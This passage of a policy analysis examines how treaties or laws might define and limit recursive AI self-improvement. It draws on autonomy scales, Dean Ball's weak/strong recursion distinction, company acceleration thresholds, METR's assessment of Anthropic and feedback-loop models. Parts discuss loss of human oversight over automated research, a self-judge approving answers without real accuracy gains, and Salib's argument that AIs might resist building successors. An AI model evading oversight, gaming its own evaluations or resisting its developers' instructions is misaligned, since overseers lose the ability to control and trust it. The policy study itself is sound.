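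Competition from China gives all American companies a reason to oppose a wait that applies only to them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, and Chinese companies did not wait, American companies would lose that lead within two to four generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because American researchers could continue working with older models.

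Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which also protect American companies from Chinese competition. If both countries adopted the same waiting period, neither would fall behind the other by obeying it. Each government would need to know when the other's laboratories had finished training a new model, but a company can keep that secret for months.

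## Attempts to separate ordinary use from self-improvement

Between September and early December 2026, researchers and policy analysts proposed several ways to separate ordinary uses of AI in AI research from recursive self-improvement. Thirty-five Chinese researchers ranked systems by how much control the AI has over its own improvement. RAND sorted the activities that could lead to self-improvement, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asked which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, drew a simpler line between AI that helps people build better AI and AI that plans and carries out the work on its own. He would bar companies from letting AI run the development of its successors without real human control, but would not ban using AI to improve AI.

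### Five levels of control

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, the Chinese researchers' paper, ranks systems by the decisions about improvement that the AI makes. It first appeared online on 10 September, a week before the date CNA gives, and had not been peer-reviewed by the end of October, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The definitions below follow The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), and the examples describe a hypothetical coding model that often misses security flaws.

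| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Engineers tell the model to write 10,000 exercises on security flaws, then train it on them |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | The model sees from its test results that it misses these flaws and decides to write the exercises |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | It starts learning a programming language that nobody had assigned |
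| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release | It changes how it searches for flaws as attackers change their methods |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | It replaces the exercises with a new training method, which later versions use and refine |

Of the 491 papers the researchers placed on this scale, 75.4% were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5. A system can reach Level 5 by changing its own method of improvement even if the new method is no better, so the count doesn't mean that 29 teams have achieved runaway self-improvement. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem.

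Researchers rarely test for such gains properly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Most of the 90 tested whether the final system was better, but only 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. One study outside this count shows why independent checks matter. A model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

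Researchers can test whether the improvement process itself has improved by running what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems that each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some comparison, but only four used the same starting system and budget.

A law against "recursively" improving AI would raise the same question of proof. A swap test could provide good evidence, but running both improvers might itself break the law. The test would also be very expensive for a frontier model. Officials could run it on small models, though the results might not hold for large ones.

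The five levels are also a poor measure of supervision. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to computing power and veto releases. A treaty that banned only Level 5 could therefore forbid a closely supervised experiment on a tiny model, yet it would allow a Level 2 system to diagnose and repair a frontier model thousands of times a day while nobody read the changes.

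*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, also uses five levels of AI autonomy in research, but it defines Level 5 differently. At its Level 4, AI plans, carries out and repeats the work within objectives people have set. At Level 5, it also chooses research objectives and coordinates the stages of research without routine human direction. An AI that invented a new training method because a manager had asked for one could be at Level 5 on the Chinese researchers' scale and Level 4 on this one. Only one of the 99 ratings in *ZGCM-1* was Level 5, and the tasks ended up between Levels 2 and 4. This spread suggests that officials should rate tasks separately instead of giving a whole laboratory one level.

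### Who sets the research agenda

RAND's October paper introduces a taxonomy of activities relevant to self-improvement and proposes policies meant to work whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Sarma and colleagues found no system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company could have kept one secret. If self-improvement means doing either of these things, everything companies have disclosed is still ordinary use.

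It is also hard to tell how close companies are to recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues found no frontier laboratory or leading hardware vendor that systematically reports how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI's ideas. The origin of ideas would be especially hard to report. If an agent suggests twenty experiments and a researcher combines two of them with an idea of her own, two honest companies could credit the result differently.

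Anthropic rates tasks from AL0 to AL5 in its automation index but publishes only totals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that such totals can hide closed loops, which are lines of research where AI leads every task.

Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks are spread evenly, AI leads two or three in each line and people lead the rest. But AI could also lead all the tasks in two of the lines and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% in both cases, even though in the second AI leads two lines of research from beginning to end.

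*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that companies report a level for each category of task and flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory. The flags would be more useful than a company-wide percentage because they would show officials which research to examine.

However, it would be a poor basis for a ban. A system that only searches for faster kernels could lead every task in its line, since a computer can propose, run and time each version. Yet *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that changing one component does not necessarily make a system better at research in general. Companies could also avoid the flag by having a person lead one trivial task in each line, such as approving the final report.

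### Arrangements that need stronger safeguards

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs a programme to develop oversight for models capable of recursive self-improvement. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* claims "broad agreement" that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". IST is writing its guidance with researchers and AI developers. Developers know how their systems work, but they also have an interest in lenient guidance.

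*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, is the first article in a series. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is helpful because the same model can be fairly harmless in one configuration and dangerous in another.

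A company might let a coding agent edit a copy of its training software, which an engineer then tests. It might let another instance of the same agent edit the live software, start large training runs, change the program that scores the results and deploy the new model. A rule could require outside approval for the second instance's combination of permissions without affecting the agent's use in offices and banks. Inspectors could check much of this from the agent's permission settings, without having to judge how creative its research was.

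Those settings are also easy to change. An engineer can grant a permission in seconds and withdraw it before an inspector arrives, so the company would have to log changes in a record that its staff and agents could not edit. A company could also split the permissions among several agents that pass work to one another, so the rule would have to cover what the group can do together.

### Weak and strong recursion

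Ball set out his distinction in November in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He says the essay gives his own views, not those of OpenAI, his employer. OpenAI would benefit from a rule that left its present methods legal, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

Ball uses *weak recursion* to mean that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. *Strong recursion* means that a technology can plan and develop its own successor without human direction. Ball knows of no case of this in history, and he points out that even humans do not design their children's brains to be better than their own.

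Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion at AI companies and almost none for strong recursion. METR had just reported faster improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers often specified those tasks, working from objectives set by managers and executives. His suspicion fits RAND's finding about research agendas, but he had no access to Anthropic's records.

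He supports laws worldwide to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. He says people should stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact". But he thinks a ban on using AI as an input to better AI would go too far, and he compares campaigners for such a ban to climate activists who began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose energy use in general.

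He objects to the wider ban partly because of the benefits it would prevent. The same progress that makes AI more dangerous in chemistry and biology could produce new materials and medicines. The software flaws that AI finds already exist, and hostile governments may already know about some of them.

Ball also argues that AI safety would suffer under a blanket ban. Every frontier company relies on increasingly capable AI to watch its agents for misbehaviour and protect its computers. Companies also use it for alignment research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This is his best argument against a ban, because people alone could not screen every action of the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform.

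Legislators could exempt safety research, as Anthropic does during its own 14-day wait, although Ball acknowledges that such research can also improve a model's capabilities. Officials would then have to judge individual projects, which is difficult but less drastic than choosing between a total ban and no limit. Amodei's proposed waiting period is another option between those extremes.

The comparison with older technologies is less convincing. In all of Ball's historical cases, such as iron and locomotives, people chose the experiments and interpreted the results, whereas AI already does some of this work. The cases show that it is normal for a technology to help make more of itself, but they give little guidance about one that also supplies most of the judgement.

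Ball's definition would also need redrafting before it went into a law. It describes strong recursion as something a technology *can* do, while he wants to forbid a lack of human control. A company might have a model that could develop its own successor but allow it to do only small tasks under close supervision. The model would be capable of strong recursion, though people would still be in control. The 2024 Beijing statement uses the words "able to", so it would forbid the model itself. Ball's principle seems to forbid only handing over control, which gives companies more freedom but requires officials to watch what they do every day.

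### When human direction becomes a formality

Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view of one expert, Yang, that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide that goal into smaller tasks on its own. Yang says that current models cannot do this. If one could, a person would still have given the order, so a company might claim that its research remained under human direction.

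Ball's essay gives two answers to this case. By his definition it is strong recursion, since the AI plans and carries out the work. But when he discusses METR's results, he treats objectives set by managers as a sign of weak recursion. In that discussion, human researchers also turn the objectives into specific tasks. If agents took over that step, managers would still set the objectives, and a law would have to say whether the recursion still counted as weak.

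His phrase "in actual fact" suggests asking whether people understand the work well enough to refuse it, which is a better test than looking for a human instruction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a threshold of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. It also describes a stage at which development is automated, people step in only for exceptions, and no rule requires documentation that a person can follow. At the next stage, the loop is fully closed and Claude starts most of the agents.

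An auditor could test whether staff understand the changes they approve by picking a recent change to a training method, asking the responsible researcher to predict the effect of reversing it, and having the company run the experiment. If the staff repeatedly guessed wrong, their approvals would mean little. The auditor would need a fair standard of comparison, though, because researchers often can't explain why even their own inventions work.

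The number of agents will make practical control harder. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball predicted that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI. If 1,000 researchers supervised 100,000 agents, each researcher would have less than five minutes per agent in an eight-hour day. They could still set priorities and investigate alarms, but would have to trust other AI systems to decide what deserved their attention.

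The difference between weak and strong recursion depends on how carefully people supervise the work, which can change while the software stays the same. A laboratory might move from weak to strong recursion during a busy month because its staff stopped reading reports. This does not make Ball's principle wrong, but it does mean that no law could prevent such a shift by regulating the model alone.

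### When ordinary use moves too fast

Weak recursion could also be dangerous while people remain firmly in charge. Ball accepts that it could make capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than ever before, which could significantly increase the risks in fields such as biomedicine, chemical design and cryptography. He does not think the danger justifies a ban, but he wants the largest companies to embed outside evaluators in their development teams, undergo audits and maintain strong cybersecurity. He also wants them to publish their safety practices and disclose incidents of misalignment or loss of control, including near misses.

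These measures would fill many of the gaps in the laws of California and New York. An embedded evaluator could also see an internal model months before its release. If governments' main problem is a lack of information, Ball's approach is sensible.

Governments may also be short of time. Suppose an evaluator discovered in March that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the government needed six months to prepare. If the company finished a more capable model in June, the government would still be unprepared, even though the warning was accurate and prompt. An audit might not help either, because it checks whether a company has followed its stated practices, and those practices might allow it to keep developing more capable models.

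Ball also thinks that money limits weak recursion. Writing code, designing experiments and producing training data with AI all use inference compute, which companies have expanded enormously. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the acceleration it measured, but Ball replies that this leaves out the compute used to run models. Budgets do limit how many agents a company can use, but only loosely, because companies keep raising them and the agents can find ways to get more research from the same chips.

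### Whether "self" matters

The word *self-improvement* may suggest an AI system that decides to make itself more powerful. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues against the common assumption that a capable system would do this because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would behave, and says his argument does not depend on AI having real mental states.

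Salib argues that an improved system could threaten the original in the same way that a superhuman AI could threaten people. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware the old one runs on. Giving both systems the same goal might not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the original has to compete with a stronger system.

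Whether a system would avoid improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise this danger, and to make sure that a more capable system shares its goals. A system that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger might do so. Salib considers safer orders much more likely. He adds that AI systems might resist an arms race among themselves better than people can, because recent work in game theory suggests they could cooperate more easily. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

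The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case with formal models in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals. According to Salib, they also assume that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem. Salib considers both assumptions debatable, and his own argument does not depend on them.

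The argument usefully corrects the idea that any capable AI would automatically try to improve itself, but it offers little protection against what companies are doing now. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI work on future models because employees tell them to, whether or not the agents want to improve themselves. Salib himself notes that people could create dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. If his argument is right, a very capable model might resist an order to build its successor, but a government would be unwise to rely on that.

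Whether a legal ban applies should not depend on the system's wishes, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove them and a company could always point out that the model was following instructions. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a director ordered a fully automated training run or that an engineer removed a required check.

The word "self" is also a problem because it can imply that one program changes its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that improvement can feed back through a whole research system of people, agents, automated tests and computers. A definition must therefore specify how much people are involved and at which points.

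New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* shows how easily the term "self-improving" misleads. It describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that varies the design, training data and learning methods of AI models, tests the changes and uses the results to choose what to try next. Its best change to one component raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human improvement. New Atlas calls this nearly three times faster at "improving itself", but the figures compare the size of the gains, not the speed. The experiments also change the models being tested, which are separate from ASI-Evolve. One of its developers says that people always propose the purpose and the core ideas, so by Ball's test this is weak recursion.

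In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) avoids both problems by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean a chain of AI systems, each of which designs a better one. He also analyses it as a choice that one party makes while a rival faces the same choice. This puts the decision with the people who start the process, and a treaty can bind them. The treaty would still have to define "successor". If a company used one model to design another with a different name, structure and training data, it could claim that the new model was not a successor. Negotiators could close that gap by counting as a successor any more capable model that the older one helped to design, but they would then have to decide how much help is enough.

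## Limits based on the speed of AI progress

A treaty could limit how much all uses of AI together speed up AI progress, instead of defining which uses count as self-improvement. A coding assistant, a faster kernel and a redesigned chip would all count to the extent that they sped up progress, and officials would not have to classify any of them. Leading AI companies already use acceleration thresholds in their safety policies. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the company's threshold.

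### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy that lists dangerous AI abilities and the safeguards each ability requires. All three policies have included AI research among these abilities. Some of their thresholds depend on what a model can do without people, and others on how much faster research goes.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 placed fully autonomous AI research at its highest risk level, "critical". Its example was a model that could "autonomously identify and validate a 2x compute efficiency improvement", which would halve the computing power needed for the same result. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further while it remained at that level.

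An April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made self-improvement a separate category. A model reaches the high level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches the critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it enables new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. The high level requires stronger security. At the critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

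Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set its lower threshold at "improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" and its upper threshold at a model that could automate all of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. A 2025 revision replaced the number with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying how large the increase must be or which period it is measured against. Crossing a threshold calls for tighter protection of the model's parameters and a review of its risks. Since September 2025, that review has also applied to large internal deployments.

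The autonomy tests in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, concerned whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could either do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic called an acceleration dramatic if one year brought as much growth as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It put average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in one year (35² = 1,225).

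Crossing that threshold called for stronger security and a written case that the company had addressed the risks of a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic's current policy still uses a doubling as its measure, but the threshold is now "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The words "attributable to AI" matter because a company can also speed up progress by buying chips or hiring people. Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop training, because earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

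### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and what might prevent further speedups.

Anthropic gave METR far more information than outsiders usually see. According to the list quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown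 calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

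METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer. Models could improve much faster at these tasks without improving as quickly at choosing research projects.

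Infobae reports that METR itself gave this as a reason the index might exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The published documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace before or after it.

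METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup but considered that number very uncertain. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mainly assisted their research and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

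Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason to redact them, but readers cannot judge how METR arrived at 80%.

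### The objection about computing power

Sceptics of the report included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. According to Hyperdimensional, the sceptics objected that the report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection. If a company increases its training compute fivefold every year, that alone may make its models improve steadily. The pace of improvement increases only if the growth in computing power speeds up or something else changes. METR ruled out a speedup in the growth of training compute, but, as Ball objects, that leaves out the chips that run research agents.

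A company that spends ten times as much on research agents may progress faster both because the agents are capable and because it can afford more of them. If either the capable model or the extra chips were missing, most of the gain might disappear, so an assessor could credit nearly all of it to AI or nearly all of it to money. The 80% estimate requires a rule for dividing such joint effects, and a treaty would have to state that rule.

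### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, thezvi writes. But a few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic amended its stock-listing filing to say that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition, Hyperdimensional reports. Companies that sell shares have good legal reasons to warn investors about possible events, so the filing was not an admission that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

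METR's figure of about two is the total acceleration, while the policy concerns acceleration attributable to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. With the same share, a total of three would give 2.6, and a total of 1.3 would give 1.24. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if the policy requires only that AI be the main cause of a doubling.

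The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline period. Anthropic's 2024 definition used early 2018 to early 2024, and METR's baseline begins just after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first of these appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline probably includes some of that faster progress. Suppose an index rose 10 points a year before 2024, 16 points a year during METR's baseline period and 30 points a year now. Progress now would be 1.9 times as fast as in METR's baseline period and three times as fast as in Anthropic's.

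McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would report on where it stood against its policy. The company's earlier reports give some reason for caution. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. According to KSL, METR later concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

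### Why AI's share of the work is not its speedup

Anthropic's index showed Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, but this does not mean that research went 26% faster. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the relation between the two:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part goes. If a project used to take 100 days and AI did 26 days' worth of the work instantly, the project would take 74 days and go about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). If AI instead did 80 days' worth ten times as fast, that part would take eight days. The other 20 days would be unchanged, so the project would take 28 days and go about 3.6 times as fast (100/28).

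The same formula gives the minimum share of working time that AI would have to take over to reach each company's threshold. Even if AI did that work instantly, the share would have to be at least half to double the pace, two thirds to reach Google DeepMind's original threefold figure, and 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold one.

These results assume that the tasks are done one after another, that AI does not speed up the rest of the work, and that checking AI's output takes no extra time. They also assume that the project stays the same, although researchers with fast assistants often run experiments they would once have skipped. Anthropic's index measures a share of work, which may differ from the share of time.

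The second assumption is clearly wrong for Anthropic, because AI also does large parts of many tasks that people still lead. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and helped people do the other 74% one and a half times as fast, the total speedup would be about two. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with the index. But waiting for chips can cancel much of the gain. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten, agents can at most double its speed.

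Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold speedup on 55% of the company's research time would make its research only about twice as fast overall.

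An earlier survey drew similar criticism. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering. Redwood wanted Anthropic's leaders to give estimates in precise terms, such as how much faster each person would have to work without AI to produce the same gain. That differs from asking how many extra staff would produce the same gain, because ten researchers cannot finish ten steps in the time of one if each step depends on the last.

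The amount of code engineers produce gives another uncertain estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model he tried. He says some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if researchers produce twice as much, they don't necessarily improve models twice as fast, because many of their ideas need large experiments and the easiest improvements tend to come first.

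### When the loop sustains itself

A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. For progress to keep accelerating without further help, each improvement in AI must cause another that is at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw AI progress as a network of causes and effects and look for loops. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an effect when its cause changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

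In the simplest case, better models raise research output, and higher research output makes better models. If the elasticity of the first link is 0.8 and that of the second is 0.5, their product is 0.4. When someone makes the model 10% better, the extra research then improves it by another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total gain of about 17%. With a product of 1.2, the later gains would be 12%, 14.4% and 17.3%. In this example, successive gains shrink if the product is below one and grow if it is above one.

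Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill also wrote METR's assessment of Anthropic with two colleagues, according to the reading list of the podcast The Long Game, so the paper and the assessment are not fully independent evidence.

Several loops can also work together. Suppose AI's direct help with training methods forms a loop with a strength of 0.6, and its help with chip design forms another with a strength of 0.5. In a simple model where both feed back into the same AI capabilities, their strengths add to 1.1, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. A treaty that limited only direct use would not cover chip design, even though the acceleration depends on it.

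*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of disease, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one.

The reproduction number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration. At 1.05, an initial 1% gain would contribute only about 1.6% ten cycles later, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in test scores. Ten cycles might take five years or ten months, depending on how quickly a company builds each model. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below one, for example if people keep finding better methods or adding chips. A doubling in the pace of progress is therefore an unreliable sign that the loop has become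 self-sustaining. A limit on the reproduction number would be much harder to enforce than a limit on pace, because inspectors would have to estimate every link in the loop.

### An acceleration threshold in a treaty

Amodei's "speed limit" requires a wait between models but does not limit the rate of progress itself. A treaty could limit that rate with an acceleration threshold, for instance by forbidding a developer to progress more than twice as fast as it did in an agreed baseline period. This would handle many small gains better than rules that restrict a defined activity, because all the gains would count towards one limit.

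Negotiators would first have to decide whether the cause of faster progress matters. If it does, a laboratory might have to take AI away from some of its teams for months to find out how fast it would progress without AI. Those teams would still benefit from models and tools that AI had already improved. A company that fell behind and then doubled its pace by copying a competitor's methods would need to prove that AI was not responsible for the speedup.

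The treaty could avoid this by limiting total acceleration from any cause. That would be much easier to measure, but it would restrict progress by human researchers. A discovery as important as the transformer could put a company over the limit even if no AI system had contributed to it. A government that mainly worries about losing control to AI would find this too broad, but one that worries about new weapons arriving before its defences are ready might accept it, because the weapons would arrive just as early whether humans or AI made the discovery.

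A fixed baseline is hard to apply to new companies, since a developer founded in 2026 has no record from 2024. A rolling baseline would treat old and new companies more alike but could permit runaway growth. If each year's progress could be up to twice as fast as the last year's, a developer that multiplied its speed by 1.9 every year would always comply, and after three years it would be progressing almost seven times as fast as at the start (1.9³ ≈ 6.9).

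Measurement also takes time. If a developer doubled its pace on 1 January and officials needed six months of results to confirm it, its models would be as advanced by 1 July as they would otherwise have been at the end of the year. OpenAI's critical threshold has the same weakness, because it requires very fast progress to continue for several months. At one generation every four weeks, a company could build three generations in the first 12 weeks. Acting on forecasts would save time but would mean stopping companies for progress they had not yet made.

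The AI Security Institute's primer considers what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. Since capabilities could outpace tests and safeguards, governments would need to know both how fast models improve and how long their own preparations take. If a thorough safety test takes eight weeks and a new model arrives every 12, testers can finish before the next one appears, but not if the pace doubles and a model arrives every six weeks. A government that could test a model in three weeks would still finish in time.

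The primer also points out that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Officials could not learn this from a speed measurement. They would need other evidence, such as which training data and code came from an earlier model and what people checked. If a shortage of chips kept progress slow, a developer could stay below the threshold even while AI did nearly all of its research.

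Almost all the evidence would have to come from the developers. A company that wanted its progress to appear slow could choose easier comparisons, delay its tests or leave its best internal model out of the results. Inspectors could reduce this risk by running their own confidential tests on every internal model, but they would need to know how many models there were. They would also need to agree on a capability index, because points on such an index are not physical units and two indexes can rank the same year of progress differently.

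METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, which had invited it in, and still could only estimate the company's pace of progress at between 1.3 and 3 times the baseline. That range was too wide to show whether Anthropic would have complied with a treaty limit of two. American and Chinese inspectors would get less cooperation, and each government would have reason to interpret the same range in its own favour. The threshold could instead be used to trigger inspections, which would not require much greater precision. If a developer's estimated pace rose above, say, 1.5 times the baseline, it could be required to admit inspectors and give them the underlying records, while any order to stop would depend on what they found.

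## Six uses of AI tested against the proposed definitions

Many ordinary uses of AI fall under some of the proposed definitions but not others. A limit on direct use would cover much of what AI agents do in a laboratory, but a ban on the autonomous development of successors would cover none of the six cases below. Other definitions often leave a case unclear because they contain a vague word or depend on facts about the whole company. Inspectors could observe a lot in each case, but would usually need the developer's records to learn how much of the work an AI system did.

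### The cases and the answers

All six cases involve developers of frontier models:

- Shared library: an engineer accepts AI-written code in a library that both a product and a training system use.
- Small experiments: agents run 1,000 experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each on a question that a person chose.
- Training data: a model writes and grades training data for its successor, a frontier model that people then train.
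- Chip software: an AI system makes a kernel run faster at an engineer's request.
- Safety research: agents look for a training method that makes models less likely to deceive people, but the method may also make the models more capable.
- Coding agent: a company sells a general coding agent, and a rival's engineers use it to build a model.

The direct-use rule would restrict work by an AI system that itself changes a model under development. The approval rule comes from the 2024 Beijing statement, which would rule out systems able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The computing limits and research restrictions come from MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, and Sanders and Casar proposed the bill. The ban on autonomous successors follows Dean Ball's principle that AI should not control the development of its successors without real human oversight. The acceleration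 threshold would forbid a developer from progressing more than twice as fast as in a baseline period. "Covered" means the rule would forbid or restrict the use.

| Case | Direct use | Human approval | Computing limits and restricted research | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Autonomous successor | Acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
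| Small experiments | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Training data | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Chip software | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Safety research | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Coding agent | Covered for the rival | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |

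Nineteen of the 36 answers are unclear. More detail, such as exactly what a manager approved before the agents started, would settle some of them. Others would stay unclear because the rule is vague.

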